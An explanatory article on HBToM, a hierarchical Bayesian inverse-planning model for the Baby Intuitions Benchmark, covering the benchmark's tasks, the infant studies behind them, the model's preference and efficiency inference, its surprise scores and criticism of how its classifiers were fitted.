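# HBToM, a Bayesian model for the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (Tan Zhi-Xuan et al., 2022)

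## What the benchmark asks and how infants perform on it

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar et al., 2022) presents HBToM, a computer model that uses eight animations of a simple agent to assess whether the agent's next action is plausible. The model was built to pass the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB), a set of grid-world animations that a group at New York University published in 2021. It scored 94.9% to 99.7% on each part of the benchmark.

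Tan Zhi-Xuan, Nishad Gothoskar, Joshua Tenenbaum and Vikash Mansinghka worked at MIT, and their coauthors Falk Pollok and Dan Gutfreund worked at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv in August 2022 and at a workshop of that year's Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS) conference. Machine Common Sense, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA, funded the work and also helped pay for the benchmark and the study that tested infants on it.

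Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behavior by attributing mental states to others. Psychologists usually use the term for reasoning about perceptions and beliefs, and Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, caution that their tasks cover a narrower part of this ability, namely reasoning about an agent's goals, its preferences and how efficiently it moves. An observer could arguably pass these tasks without attributing any mental states. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) shows how an action can be explained with or without mental states, using two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" gives an outcome that makes the action sensible, while "It wanted to be on the other side" adds a state of mind.

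"Bayesian" refers to a rule for updating probabilities. The prior is the probabilities an observer assigns before seeing evidence, and the posterior is the updated probabilities afterwards. Someone who knows nothing about an agent might think it equally likely to go to a red object or a blue one. After the agent has gone to the blue object eight times, the posterior probability of blue is much higher, so a ninth trip to the red object is surprising.

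### Reading surprise from looking time

Because infants cannot report surprise, psychologists measure how long infants look at events. In the violation-of-expectation method, researchers show infants one kind of event until they are used to it, then show them two different outcomes. If the infants look longer at one outcome, researchers infer that it clashed with something the infants expected.

Amanda Woodward's 1998 study of reaching is the model for one of BIB's tasks. Infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, for example a ball on the left with a bear on the right. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. In one test event the hand followed a new path to the ball, and in the other it followed the old path to the bear. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand reached for the bear, even though they had already seen the hand follow that path. Five-month-olds showed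 a similar but weaker pattern. Nine-month-olds did not show the pattern when an inanimate object about the size of the arm touched the toy instead.

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995) used moving circles instead of hands. The 12-month-olds saw a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. Infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight across. A control group that had seen the same jumps with no obstacle in the way looked equally long at both test events.

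In both studies, the surprising outcome was the one that looked more familiar. An infant drawn only to visual novelty would have looked longer at the new path, so novelty does not easily explain longer looks at the old one. Critics have nonetheless suspected for decades that the method's results reflect noise or visual confounds. In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months and found that infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones. The effect was small (0.29 in standardized units) but reliable. Visual novelty had an effect of similar size (0.24). The response to unexpected events depended on age, while the response to visual novelty depended on how thoroughly infants had got used to the earlier events. One test found signs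 of publication bias and another did not, so the true effect may be somewhat smaller. In *The violation-of-expectation paradigm*, Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) make the case for the method and acknowledge that their review is not neutral between theories.

### The five task sets

BIB moves this design into a 10 × 10 grid seen from above. Agents, objects and tools are plain shapes without eyes or limbs. Each episode has eight familiarization trials, which show how an agent usually behaves, and one test trial, whose plausibility the observer must judge. Gandhi and colleagues made five sets of these episodes.

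In the **preference** task, the agent starts from a fixed spot during familiarization and goes to the same one of two objects every time. The objects stay in roughly the same places, so the agent might be after the object or the place. At test, the objects have swapped positions. The expected outcome is that the agent goes to the same object in its new place, and the unexpected outcome is that it goes to the other object, which is now in the old place.

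**Multi-agent.** The agent again picks one object consistently, but now the objects appear all over the grid. Each test pair keeps the destination the same and varies whether the familiar agent or a newcomer goes there. The destination is the familiar agent's preferred object in one pair and the other object in the second. The observer has seen only the familiar agent choose, so that agent's move to the preferred object should seem more plausible than the newcomer's, and its move to the other object less plausible.

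**Inaccessible goal.** Familiarization is the same as in the multi-agent set, with one agent consistently choosing the same object. At test, the agent goes to the object it does not prefer. In one outcome, black barriers surround the preferred object. In the other, the agent can reach both objects, so its choice is unexpected.

In the **instrumental action** task, a green barrier surrounds the goal object. The agent fetches a key and puts it into a lock, the barrier disappears, and the agent goes to the object. There are three kinds of test pair. In the first, the barrier is absent, and in the second, it is present but not in the way. In both of these, the agent should go straight to the object rather than to the key. In the third, the agent goes to the key in both outcomes, which makes sense only where the barrier blocks the object.

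**Efficiency.** The agent takes an efficient path around a barrier to its goal. At test, the barrier is gone or has moved. In the "path control" pairs, the unexpected outcome repeats the old path, which is now an unnecessary detour. Because a detour also takes longer, an observer might be reacting only to the length of the clip. The "time control" pairs therefore start the goal closer to the agent in the unexpected outcome, so that the inefficient and efficient trips take the same time. The "irrational agent" pairs instead show an inefficient path in both test trials, but in one episode the agent had always moved efficiently before, while in the other it had taken detours from the start with no barrier in its way.

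Several of these pairs include, instead of an expected outcome, one that the observer has no particular reason to predict or be surprised by. Gandhi and colleagues label these outcomes "no expectation". They are the newcomer's choices, the forced choice of the second-best object, and the irrational agent's detour. The observer only needs to find them less surprising than the other outcome in the pair.

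The unexpected outcome usually resembles familiarization more closely than the expected one does, for the same reason as in Woodward's study. A program that rated clips by their visual similarity to earlier clips would therefore get the preference pairs wrong. But it could get the instrumental pairs right where the barrier blocks the object, because there the expected outcome repeats what the observer has already seen.

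The benchmark measures pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the observer rates the expected (or "no expectation") outcome as more plausible than the unexpected one. Only the order of the ratings matters, so 0.51 and 0.49 count the same as 0.99 and 0.01. Gandhi and colleagues generated 1,000 episodes per task set, each with two outcomes, and controlled the layouts so that the preferred object was not consistently nearer or farther away. With 1,000 pairs, an observer who guessed would score within about three points of the 50% expected by chance 95% of the time. A score far below 50% therefore indicates a consistent wrong expectation, such as the belief that agents go to places rather than objects. The benchmark also includes 28,000 background episodes for training learned models.

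### Eleven-month-olds watch BIB

The expected answers for these pairs came from earlier infant studies with hands, puppets and other displays. In 2021, it was not yet known whether infants respond the same way to shapes in an overhead maze. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested this with 11-month-olds over Zoom in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*. Caretakers kept their eyes closed during the videos, and an experimenter who did not know which trial was playing recorded when the infant looked at the screen. Each video froze once the agent reached an object, and the last frame stayed up until the infant had looked away for two seconds or a minute had passed.

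The first experiment tested 26 infants on two tasks, with 24 sessions for each. On the preference task, which the infant study calls "goal-directed", infants looked for 8.5 seconds on average when the agent went to the new object and 5.3 seconds when it stayed with the old one (p = .040). On the efficiency task, they averaged 12.5 seconds for the inefficient path and 8.0 for the efficient one (p = .016). Gandhi and colleagues, who first reported these figures in a workshop paper, noted as a weakness that the inefficient trip made a longer video. When they timed looking from the end of the video instead, both differences shrank to a little over two seconds and neither was statistically significant (p = .090 and .159). This stricter measure, though, misses any surprise infants show while the agent is still moving.

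For the second experiment, Stojnić and colleagues preregistered their analysis, made the efficiency clips equally long for each infant and tested all of BIB's task sets. They split efficiency into two tasks, one with an efficient agent and one with an inefficient agent, for a total of six tasks. Fifty-eight infants took part and 32 completed all six, giving between 47 and 49 sessions per task.

| BIB task set | Task in the infant study | p-value | Result |
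|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Goal-directed | .049 | Longer looking at the unexpected outcome |
| Multi-agent | Multi-agent | .071 | Not significant; longer looking at the expected outcome |
| Inaccessible goal | Inaccessible goal | .891 | No significant difference |
| Efficiency | Efficient agent | .008 | Longer looking at the unexpected outcome |
| Efficiency | Inefficient agent | .119 | No significant difference |
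| Instrumental action | Instrumental action | .853 | No significant difference |

Across the six tasks combined, infants did not look reliably longer at unexpected outcomes (p = .133). The efficient-agent result is the better supported of the two successes. It remained significant after the correction for video length, and would narrowly remain so after a standard adjustment for running six tests. The goal-directed result would not remain significant after that adjustment, but it repeats a finding from the first experiment and agrees with a long line of earlier work. Liu and Spelke (2016), for instance, found that 6-month-olds expect an agent to take the most efficient path available.

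### The four tasks without an effect

Stojnić and colleagues offer an explanation for each null result, and most of these concern the displays. In the multi-agent task, the new agent appeared only in the expected outcome, and novel shapes attract attention in themselves. That would also explain why infants looked somewhat longer at the expected outcome. Buresh and Woodward (2007), who found that infants tie goals to particular people, showed the new person in both outcomes.

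The layout of the barriers in the inaccessible-goal task changed between familiarization and test. Infants may have been surprised that an object had become unreachable, or they may have taken the new layout for a different place, where the agent's old goal might not apply. The earlier success that Gandhi and colleagues cite for this task is a 2013 study by Scott and Baillargeon, in which 16-month-olds expected an agent to reach for an object in an open container rather than an identical one under a lid. Those infants were five months older than the ones who watched BIB.

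Age may matter for instrumental actions too. Sommerville and Woodward showed in 2005 that 12-month-olds understand that someone can pull a cloth to get the toy on it. Woo (2023), in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, reports that when someone opens a box with a toy inside, toddlers and older infants infer that the toy is the goal, but younger infants do not. Infants are also familiar with cloths and boxes, but not with the benchmark's key, a triangle that makes a green wall vanish. Stojnić and colleagues suspect that infants could not tell what the key did. In earlier studies with unfamiliar tools, infants were allowed to handle the tool first.

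The inefficient-agent task is the most awkward case because researchers disagree about what infants should expect. Infants in Gergely and colleagues' control group had no expectation about an agent that had been jumping for no reason. In *Teleological Stance*, a 2021 student thesis that pooled 15 papers, infants looked longer at inefficient action overall (d = 0.43), but 17 control conditions similarly showed no effect. The thesis concludes that infants probably stop expecting efficiency once an agent has been inefficient. Stojnić and colleagues cite Liu and Spelke for the opposite result in a different situation, where infants expected a previously inefficient agent to become efficient once a new obstacle appeared. Gandhi and colleagues had cited the same study two years earlier as evidence that infants form no expectation.

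BIB counts an observer as correct if an inefficient path surprises it more from a previously efficient agent than from a previously inefficient one. The closest test in the infant data compared looking patterns between the two efficiency tasks and found no significant difference (p = .484), so the data do not support BIB's criterion. They also do not establish the claim by Stojnić and colleagues that infants expect efficiency from both kinds of agent, which relies on a non-significant result (p = .119).

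None of the four null results shows that 11-month-olds lack the ability being tested. If an infant's looking times to the two outcomes correlate at about 0.5, a sample of 48 has only about an even chance of detecting an effect as small as the average that Kunin and colleagues found. The results with p-values of .891 and .853 make a large effect unlikely with these particular videos, but the other two are weaker evidence against one. *Growth from uncertainty*, an article on replication problems in infant research, lists further reasons for caution about both failures and successes, including small samples, unstandardized measurements and temperamental participants.

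No direct replication of the six-task study seems to have appeared by December 2026, but some recent studies address related questions. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, found that 3-month-olds can learn that a person's goal is an object or that it is a place, but do not initially assume it is an object. The expectation behind BIB's preference task may therefore not be present from the beginning. *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* (March 2026) used displays in which one gloved hand stopped another from collecting blocks, and concludes that infants assume a single agent acts coherently. That fits the idea behind BIB's multi-agent task, though the displays have little in common with BIB's. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (July 2026) points to an earlier finding by Duh and Wang that 14-month-olds attribute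 a goal to an inconsistent person only if the person's first three choices agree. BIB's agents meet that condition because they make the same choice eight times in a row.

*Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), a replication across many laboratories on a related topic, did not find the preference for helpful characters that earlier infant studies had reported. It measured which character infants chose by hand, not how long they looked, so it is not direct evidence against the studies behind BIB. No one has yet replicated those studies on that scale with BIB's own videos.

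## How the model infers preferences and efficiency

HBToM uses inverse planning to infer the goal of the agent in the animation. It treats the agent as a planner that wants to reach one of the objects. For each object, the model computes which moves a sensible agent would make to get there. It then compares these with the agent's actual moves and raises the probability of the goals that fit best.

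### Where the approach comes from

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, put this idea into mathematical form and tested it on adults. Their model applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior. The middle term, the likelihood, is the probability that an agent with this goal would act as it did, and it comes from a model of planning.

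Sixteen participants watched a small circle move through a maze with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was. A model in which the goal could change along the way matched their ratings closely (average correlation 0.97), while one with a single fixed goal matched them less well (0.82). But a crude rule based only on the latest move reached 0.96, so most of the animations could not distinguish inference based on planning from this shortcut. When the circle had gone around a wall with a gap in it, participants doubted that it was heading for a goal it could have reached through the gap, even if its latest steps pointed equally to two goals. The crude rule could not account for this because it left out the earlier steps. HBToM allows only one goal per trial, which suits BIB because each clip shows a single trip to a single object.

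*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to beliefs. In one of its animations, a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck, finds a Lebanese truck around the corner and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that the student most wanted a Mexican truck, which was nowhere in the scene, and had believed it was around the corner. HBToM does not infer beliefs and assumes that agents know where everything is.

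HBToM is "hierarchical" because it places an agent's preferences and efficiency at a level above its individual goals. Preferences and efficiency persist across trials, while the agent chooses a goal in each trial. The observer can therefore treat eight separate clips as evidence about one agent. Without the upper level, the observer would start from scratch with every clip and have no particular expectation for the ninth. In 2009, Baker and colleagues sketched a scheme in which general preferences apply across situations and goals arise within each one, but they left a formal version for later work.

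Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compare their model to hierarchical Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's rewards from its behavior. Earlier methods often fixed in advance how far the agent's actions fall short of the best ones. Choi and Kim (2015), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that accuracy depended on this choice, so they put a prior on the parameter and estimated it from the data. They also applied their method to 1,861 taxi trips in San Francisco, assuming that drivers' road preferences stayed the same while their destinations changed. HBToM similarly separates lasting traits from changing goals, but its observer must also infer the destination.

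In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) developed a method for inferring goals while the agent is still moving. Their simulated agents plan only part of the route at a time, so they can backtrack or get stuck. They criticized the usual model, in which an agent's actions are the best ones plus some random noise, for ignoring how hard planning can be and for requiring the observer to work out the best route to every possible goal in advance. HBToM still uses random noise, but the criticism matters less in BIB, where finding the best route across a 10 × 10 grid takes little computation.

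### Preferences and efficiency

HBToM is a generative model, meaning that it describes step by step how an agent's behavior comes about. Inference runs this description in reverse.

The agent's **preference vector**, θ, contains the probability that the agent will choose each object as its goal. The observer does not know θ, so the observer needs a prior over the possible values of θ. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes every possible set of preferences equally likely at the start.

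A Dirichlet distribution works like a tally. The numbers in this example are not from the paper. With two objects, A and B, the flat prior is Dirichlet(1, 1), as if the observer had already seen the agent choose each object once. Each further choice adds one to that object's count, so eight choices of A give Dirichlet(9, 1). The predicted probability of A is its share of the total, 9/10, or 0.9. It would be 0.67 after one choice of A, 0.83 after four, and 0.8 if one of the eight choices had gone to B.

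The agent's **efficiency parameter**, β, is high when it takes direct routes to its goal and zero when it moves at random. The prior on β is an inverse-gamma distribution, which covers all positive numbers. With both settings at 1 (a = b = 1), it peaks at β = 0.5 and has a long tail of high values. To simplify the calculation, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replace it with five values between 0.2 and 0.8. About 71% of the original distribution lies above 0.8, so this step excludes nearly perfect agents, and even the most efficient agent in the model makes a fair number of poor moves.

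### Choosing a goal

At the start of each trial, the agent picks a goal at random according to θ, regardless of distance. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) describes a similar model with language input, which instead gives nearer objects a higher prior probability. In HBToM, an agent that crosses the whole grid to reach B provides the same evidence of a preference for B as one that started beside it. This does little harm in BIB, because its layouts control for distance.

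When the agent cannot reach one of the objects, the model applies an operation called FEASIBILIZE, which removes unreachable objects from θ and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the preferences are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and black barriers surround A. FEASIBILIZE removes A and rescales B's probability from 0.1 to 1, so the model predicts that the agent will go to B.

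This step also means that a trip to B is not evidence of a preference for B when B is the only object within reach, because every agent would go there. The agent's underlying θ does not change, so A becomes the likely choice again once the barriers are gone. The model assumes that the agent knows from the start which objects it cannot reach, so it does not predict that an agent will walk up to the barrier and turn back.

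### Planning a route

To predict the agent's moves, the model needs the cost of each move. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the rules of BIB's world by hand in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard language for planning problems. A PDDL rule specifies what must be true before an action and what the action changes. For example, an agent can use a key only if it is holding the key and standing next to the lock. It can also pick up objects in neighboring squares and move to any free neighboring square, including diagonally. Each action costs 1 unit, except that a diagonal move costs √2 (about 1.41) because it is longer. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used the same movement costs in 2009.

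These rules cover the instrumental task without a separate theory of tools. When the green barrier blocks the object, the most efficient route includes fetching the key and opening the lock. When the barrier is missing or out of the way, going to the key first usually makes the route less efficient.

The model finds the lowest-cost routes with A* search, an algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to explore the most promising routes first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues calculate the cost of reaching the goal only from the states the agent visits and their immediate neighbors, rather than from every state of the grid, because only those costs are needed to judge the moves the agent made and the ones it passed up.

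The costs become probabilities through a Boltzmann policy:

π(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the sum runs over every action a′ available in that state. Q(s, a) is the negative of the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent takes action a and then follows the lowest-cost route. Actions with a lower total cost therefore have higher Q-values and higher probabilities. If β is zero, all actions are equally likely. The higher β is, the more probability goes to the best action.

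*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* notes that this formula can account for unsystematic departures from the best route, but not for other forms of approximate rationality. BIB's inefficient agents arguably depart from it systematically, since their detours would make sense if a barrier were there. HBToM can explain such a path only as a run of random errors by an agent with low β. Inferring a low β makes later inefficiency less surprising, as the benchmark requires, but does not make the model predict another detour of the same shape.

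### What each move reveals

A second illustration, again with invented numbers, shows how the observer learns about efficiency. Suppose that at every step the agent can make either the best move or one that costs 2 units more, such as a step directly away from the goal that it must then undo. The Boltzmann formula gives the following probabilities for the highest and lowest values of β in the model:

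| | β = 0.8 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One optimal move | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| One wasteful move | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Five optimal moves in a row | 0.40 | 0.077 |
| Five wasteful moves in a row | 0.00013 | 0.010 |

Five optimal moves favor the higher β by about 5 to 1, and five wasteful moves favor the lower β by about 78 to 1. Wasteful moves are stronger evidence because efficient agents seldom make them, whereas inefficient agents often make optimal moves by chance. A few wasteful moves can therefore outweigh a longer run of optimal ones.

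These odds reflect only how well the two values fit the moves. The final odds also depend on the prior, and the inverse-gamma curve is about 2.7 times as high at 0.8 as at 0.2. If the five-value version keeps these proportions, the final odds are about 14 to 1 for the higher β after five optimal moves and 29 to 1 for the lower β after five wasteful ones.

The two-move example is simplified, since an agent in the open can step in eight directions. With all eight free and the goal several squares straight ahead, the best step has a probability of only 0.32 at β = 0.8 and 0.17 at β = 0.2. Both are lower than in the two-move example because many of the alternatives are only slightly worse. Five best steps favor the higher β by about 28 to 1, so efficient movement is stronger evidence here than in the two-move example.

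Efficiency also determines how much a step reveals about the agent's goal. The agent that has chosen A eight times might now take three steps toward B and directly away from A. If its β is 0.8, the probability that B is its goal rises from 0.1 to 0.93. If its β is 0.2, the probability rises only to 0.27, because an agent that wanders could easily take those steps on its way to A. The model therefore has to estimate the goal and β together, and changes in both estimates contribute to its surprise scores.

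### How the calculation stays small

Bayesian inference can become very slow because the observer has to consider every combination of unknowns. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid most of this work by simplifying the problem. BIB's data are free of noise, so the model treats the position of everything in the grid as known. An observer working from blurry or partly hidden images would also have to infer what was there.

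With five values of β and two possible goals, the observer has only ten combinations to weigh in a trial. The calculation for θ is exact, because adding an observed goal to the counts of a Dirichlet distribution gives another Dirichlet distribution. This requires the observer to know which goal the agent had. If the goal remained uncertain, the exact answer would be a weighted mixture of Dirichlet distributions, with more components after every trial. In BIB the agent ends each familiarization trial at its goal, which leaves little doubt about what the goal was.

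The model also treats agents as independent, so nothing it learns about one affects its predictions about another. For a new agent, it starts with the flat prior and assigns a 0.5 probability to each object, compared with 0.9 for the familiar agent's usual choice. BIB's multi-agent task requires this difference. However, the independence assumption also prevents the model from learning what agents are generally like. After observing a hundred agents that all chose A, it would still assign a 0.5 probability to the next one choosing A. Adding a further level to the hierarchy, with a prior over whole populations of agents, could remove this limitation.

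Later work uses much of the same method. *InversePlanning.jl*, a software library from the same MIT group, probcomp, combines PDDL with Gen, a system for writing probabilistic models. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) uses the library to infer the goals and beliefs of agents in a game. Like HBToM, it checks every combination instead of sampling some, but it keeps β at 0.5 throughout four experiments. HBToM could not fix β because BIB's efficiency task depends on telling efficient agents from inefficient ones.

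### Goals can only be objects

The model learns which object an agent prefers, but the assumption that agents pursue objects at all is built in. Every entry in θ stands for an object, so the model cannot represent a preference for a place.

This matters most in the preference task, which Gandhi and colleagues designed to test whether an observer explains the agent's behavior by the object it chooses or the location it goes to. HBToM can explain the behavior only by the object, so when the objects trade places and the agent returns to the old location, the model must infer that the agent has switched to the other object.

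The eight clips alone could not have settled whether the agent was pursuing the object or the place. If the object stayed in exactly the same square throughout, each clip would fit both explanations equally well, and an observer who began with equal confidence in both would end that way. Under one explanation, the agent chooses the old object with probability 0.9, and under the other, it goes to the old place with probability 0.9. When the objects are swapped, these predictions cancel out, and each object has a probability of 0.5. In BIB the positions vary a little, which gives an observer some evidence for the object, but most of the expectation has to come from the observer's prior assumptions.

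The same may be true of infants, since a strong initial assumption about objects would explain why older infants succeed at Woodward's task. Woo's results with 3-month-olds suggest that this assumption develops during the first year. If so, HBToM describes an observer that already has the assumption, but it does not explain how the assumption develops.

Later models consider far more goals. Zhi-Xuan's *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (2025) reports inference over hundreds of possible goals at faster than real-time speed. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) uses no fixed list and instead proposes goals as the evidence comes in. For instance, when an agent stacking lettered blocks puts "i" on "n", the model proposes that the agent may be spelling "pink". Such a model could add places to its list of possible goals. To pass BIB's preference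 task, it would still need a prior that favors objects, because the familiarization clips fit a preference for an object and a preference for a place almost equally well.

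## How the model scores surprising behavior

By the end of a test trial, HBToM is usually confident about the agent's goal, whether or not the agent behaved unexpectedly. If an agent has chosen A eight times, the final posterior puts nearly all its probability on B if the agent now walks to B, and on A if it goes to A again. The final posterior therefore doesn't show which trip was more plausible, which is what BIB tests. To judge that, the model has to compare its final beliefs with its earlier ones. *Novelty or Surprise?*, an article on how the two concepts differ, notes that the most prominent theories of surprise also involve a comparison, between an expected observation and an actual one.

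### Three measures of surprise

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues calculate three surprise scores for each test trial:

Goal surprise = maxₜ TV(Pₜ(g), P₀(g))

Efficiency surprise = maxₜ TV(Pₜ(β), P₀(β))

Likelihood surprise = maxₜ [log P(o₀) − log P(oₜ | o₀, …, oₜ₋₁)]

P₀ is the model's belief at the start of the trial and Pₜ is its belief at time t. The agent's goal is g, its efficiency is β, and oₜ is what the observer sees at time t. TV stands for total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions:

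TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Total variation runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. With only two objects, it equals the size of the change in either object's probability. If A's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, B's rises from 0.1 to 0.8 and the total variation is 0.7.

Each score is the largest value reached during the trial. So if an agent sets off toward B and then turns back to A, the goal surprise score is still high, even though the final posterior agrees with the original prediction. Gandhi and colleagues likewise scored the neural networks they tested by the step with the largest prediction error, because averaging over all steps consistently gave lower scores on the benchmark.

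Total variation measures how much a belief changes but not in which direction, so an agent that suddenly becomes more efficient can get as high a surprise score as one that becomes less efficient. It also ignores the distances between the five values of β. Moving all the probability from 0.8 to 0.2 counts the same as moving it from 0.8 to the next value down, about 0.57.

Likelihood surprise instead measures how improbable an observation was. When both outcomes in a pair start from the same scene, the first term is the same for both, and the comparison depends on the least probable step in each. This score can detect a move that makes little sense for any goal the model considers.

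*Information Theoretic Characterization of Uncertainty Distinguishes Surprise From Accuracy Signals* describes a similar distinction in neuroscience and AI. "Shannon surprise" is high when an event is improbable, while "Bayesian surprise" is high when an event changes the observer's beliefs. The usual formula for Bayesian surprise is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. HBToM's goal and efficiency scores also measure changes in belief, but they use total variation. If the goal becomes certain by the end of the trial, the two formulas rank outcomes in the same order, since both give a higher score to a goal that seemed less likely beforehand.

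### From surprise to plausibility

A logistic classifier converts each surprise score x into a rating between 0 and 1. The weight w controls how sharply the rating changes with x, and the bias b shifts the curve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give these coefficients:

| Score | w | b |
|---|---|---|
| Goal surprise | −11.81 | 5.96 |
| Efficiency surprise | −9.42 | 5.90 |
| Likelihood surprise | −0.2 | 2.0 |

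The paper's formula is f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(wx + b)). With negative weights, the rating rises as surprise increases, which is the opposite of what the text describes. The preprint and the workshop version have the same formula and coefficients.

The usual logistic formula, f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wx + b))), has a minus sign that the printed one lacks, and it gives the behavior described in the text. The most likely explanation is a printing error, because with the printed formula the model would pick the wrong outcome in most preference pairs and score far below 50%, whereas its reported accuracy on that task is close to 100%. Checking the code in the SolvingBIB.jl repository would show which formula Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran. The ratings below use the usual formula unless otherwise noted.

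The overall plausibility is the product of the three ratings, so one very low rating makes the whole trial implausible. For example, ratings of 0.01, 0.99 and 0.85 multiply to about 0.008, while their average would be 0.62. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues interpret the product as the probability that the trial is expected. It is not well calibrated, though, because a trial with zero on all three surprise scores would get only 0.88. This does not affect accuracy on BIB, where only the order of the trials' overall ratings matters.

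### Goal ratings in three tasks

After the agent goes to A eight times, the model gives a probability of 0.9 that A is the agent's goal. The table covers the case where the agent's goal becomes certain during the test trial and the model's belief moves steadily toward that goal.

| Task and outcome | Goal's starting probability | Goal surprise | Rating, usual formula | Rating, printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
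| Preference: agent goes to A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.992 | 0.008 |
| Preference: agent goes to B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.991 |
| Multi-agent: newcomer goes to either object | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.514 | 0.486 |
| Inaccessible goal: agent goes to B because A is blocked | 1 | 0 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

In the multi-agent task, the newcomer's rating of about 0.51 falls between the familiar agent's ratings for A and B, so the model orders both kinds of pair correctly.

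The newcomer's choice produces a goal surprise of 0.5, even though the model had no reason to expect one object over the other. The choice gives the observer new information, and the score counts any change in belief as surprise. BIB's "no expectation" label fits this intermediate score only because the benchmark compares it with more extreme ones.

When barriers surround A, the model already predicts B with certainty, so the trip to B changes nothing. When A is within reach, the model rates the same trip 0.009, as in the preference task.

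These orderings can hold with fewer than eight familiarization trials. After one trip to A, A's probability is 0.67, and the goal ratings in the preference task would be 0.88 for A and 0.13 for B. More trials widen this gap, so differences in the other two ratings affect the result less.

### Efficient and inefficient agents

Goal surprise cannot help when there is only one possible goal, as in the efficiency task, so the model relies on changes in its estimate of β. After eight efficient trips, it assigns most of the probability to high values of β. A needless detour then shifts some probability to lower values, which increases efficiency surprise. If the agent has been taking detours from the start, lower values already have most of the probability, so another detour changes the estimate little.

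It is less clear how far a single detour shifts the estimate, because eight familiarization trials provide much more evidence than one detour. Suppose an agent in an open grid takes five optimal steps in each familiarization trial. If the model carries all of this evidence forward, β = 0.8 becomes more than 7,000 times as probable as the next lower value. Five steps directly away from the goal would reduce this ratio by a factor of only about three, leaving efficiency surprise below 0.001.

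Zhi-Xuan and colleagues state that beliefs about goals carry over from one trial to the next, but they do not give a rule for how beliefs about efficiency do. BIB's agents also move continuously, and converting their paths to grid steps probably makes even efficient agents look somewhat inefficient. That would make the model's estimate of β less certain and high surprise scores more likely.

If the estimate hardly changed, likelihood surprise could still separate the two agents. In the open-grid example, a step directly away from the goal has a probability of 0.065 if β is 0.8 and 0.11 if β is 0.2. If we treat the starting scene as certain, the likelihood ratings would be 0.81 for the efficient agent and 0.83 for the inefficient one. That difference would be enough to separate them when the other ratings are equal.

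### Tuning the classifiers

Training a classifier to separate plausible from implausible trials requires examples of both. BIB's 28,000 background episodes contain only expected outcomes, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated 220 episodes that resembled the evaluation episodes but were already in the symbolic form the planner uses.

They used this set to fit the weights and biases for goal and efficiency surprise together. They minimized cross-entropy, which penalizes confident wrong ratings most heavily, plus a small penalty for large weights. They set the two likelihood coefficients by hand to account for outliers, because the synthetic data might not match the test data.

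The hand-set curve is very gradual. The rating falls to 0.5 only when likelihood surprise reaches 10, meaning that a step is about 22,000 times less probable than the starting scene. Ordinary bad moves are much less surprising. At β = 0.8 in the open-grid example, the best step is about five times as probable as a step directly away from the goal, and the two steps have ratings of 0.855 and 0.811. The gradual curve limits how much one strange step, which may result from the conversion to grid squares, can lower the overall plausibility.

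In *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) declined to compare their neural network with HBToM. They objected that HBToM makes strong assumptions and uses a "tailored definition of expectedness", with classifiers trained on data similar to the evaluation set. Their network, like those of Gandhi and colleagues, learns only from the background episodes and rates a trial by its prediction error.

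BIB's rules permit HBToM's assumptions. Gandhi and colleagues wrote that they did not intend to limit models to the background training and that models could use additional prior knowledge. The objection is that a comparison could mislead readers if it presented HBToM and the networks as having started with the same information.

The objection to the synthetic episodes is stronger. BIB's evaluation tasks deliberately differ from its training tasks, to test whether a model can combine what it has learned in new situations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fitted HBToM's classifiers to situations like those in the evaluation, including implausible outcomes that the networks never saw in training. They needed another source of data because BIB's training data lacks such outcomes, but using it still gave HBToM an advantage over the networks. They also do not say which data they used to set the coefficients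 by hand.

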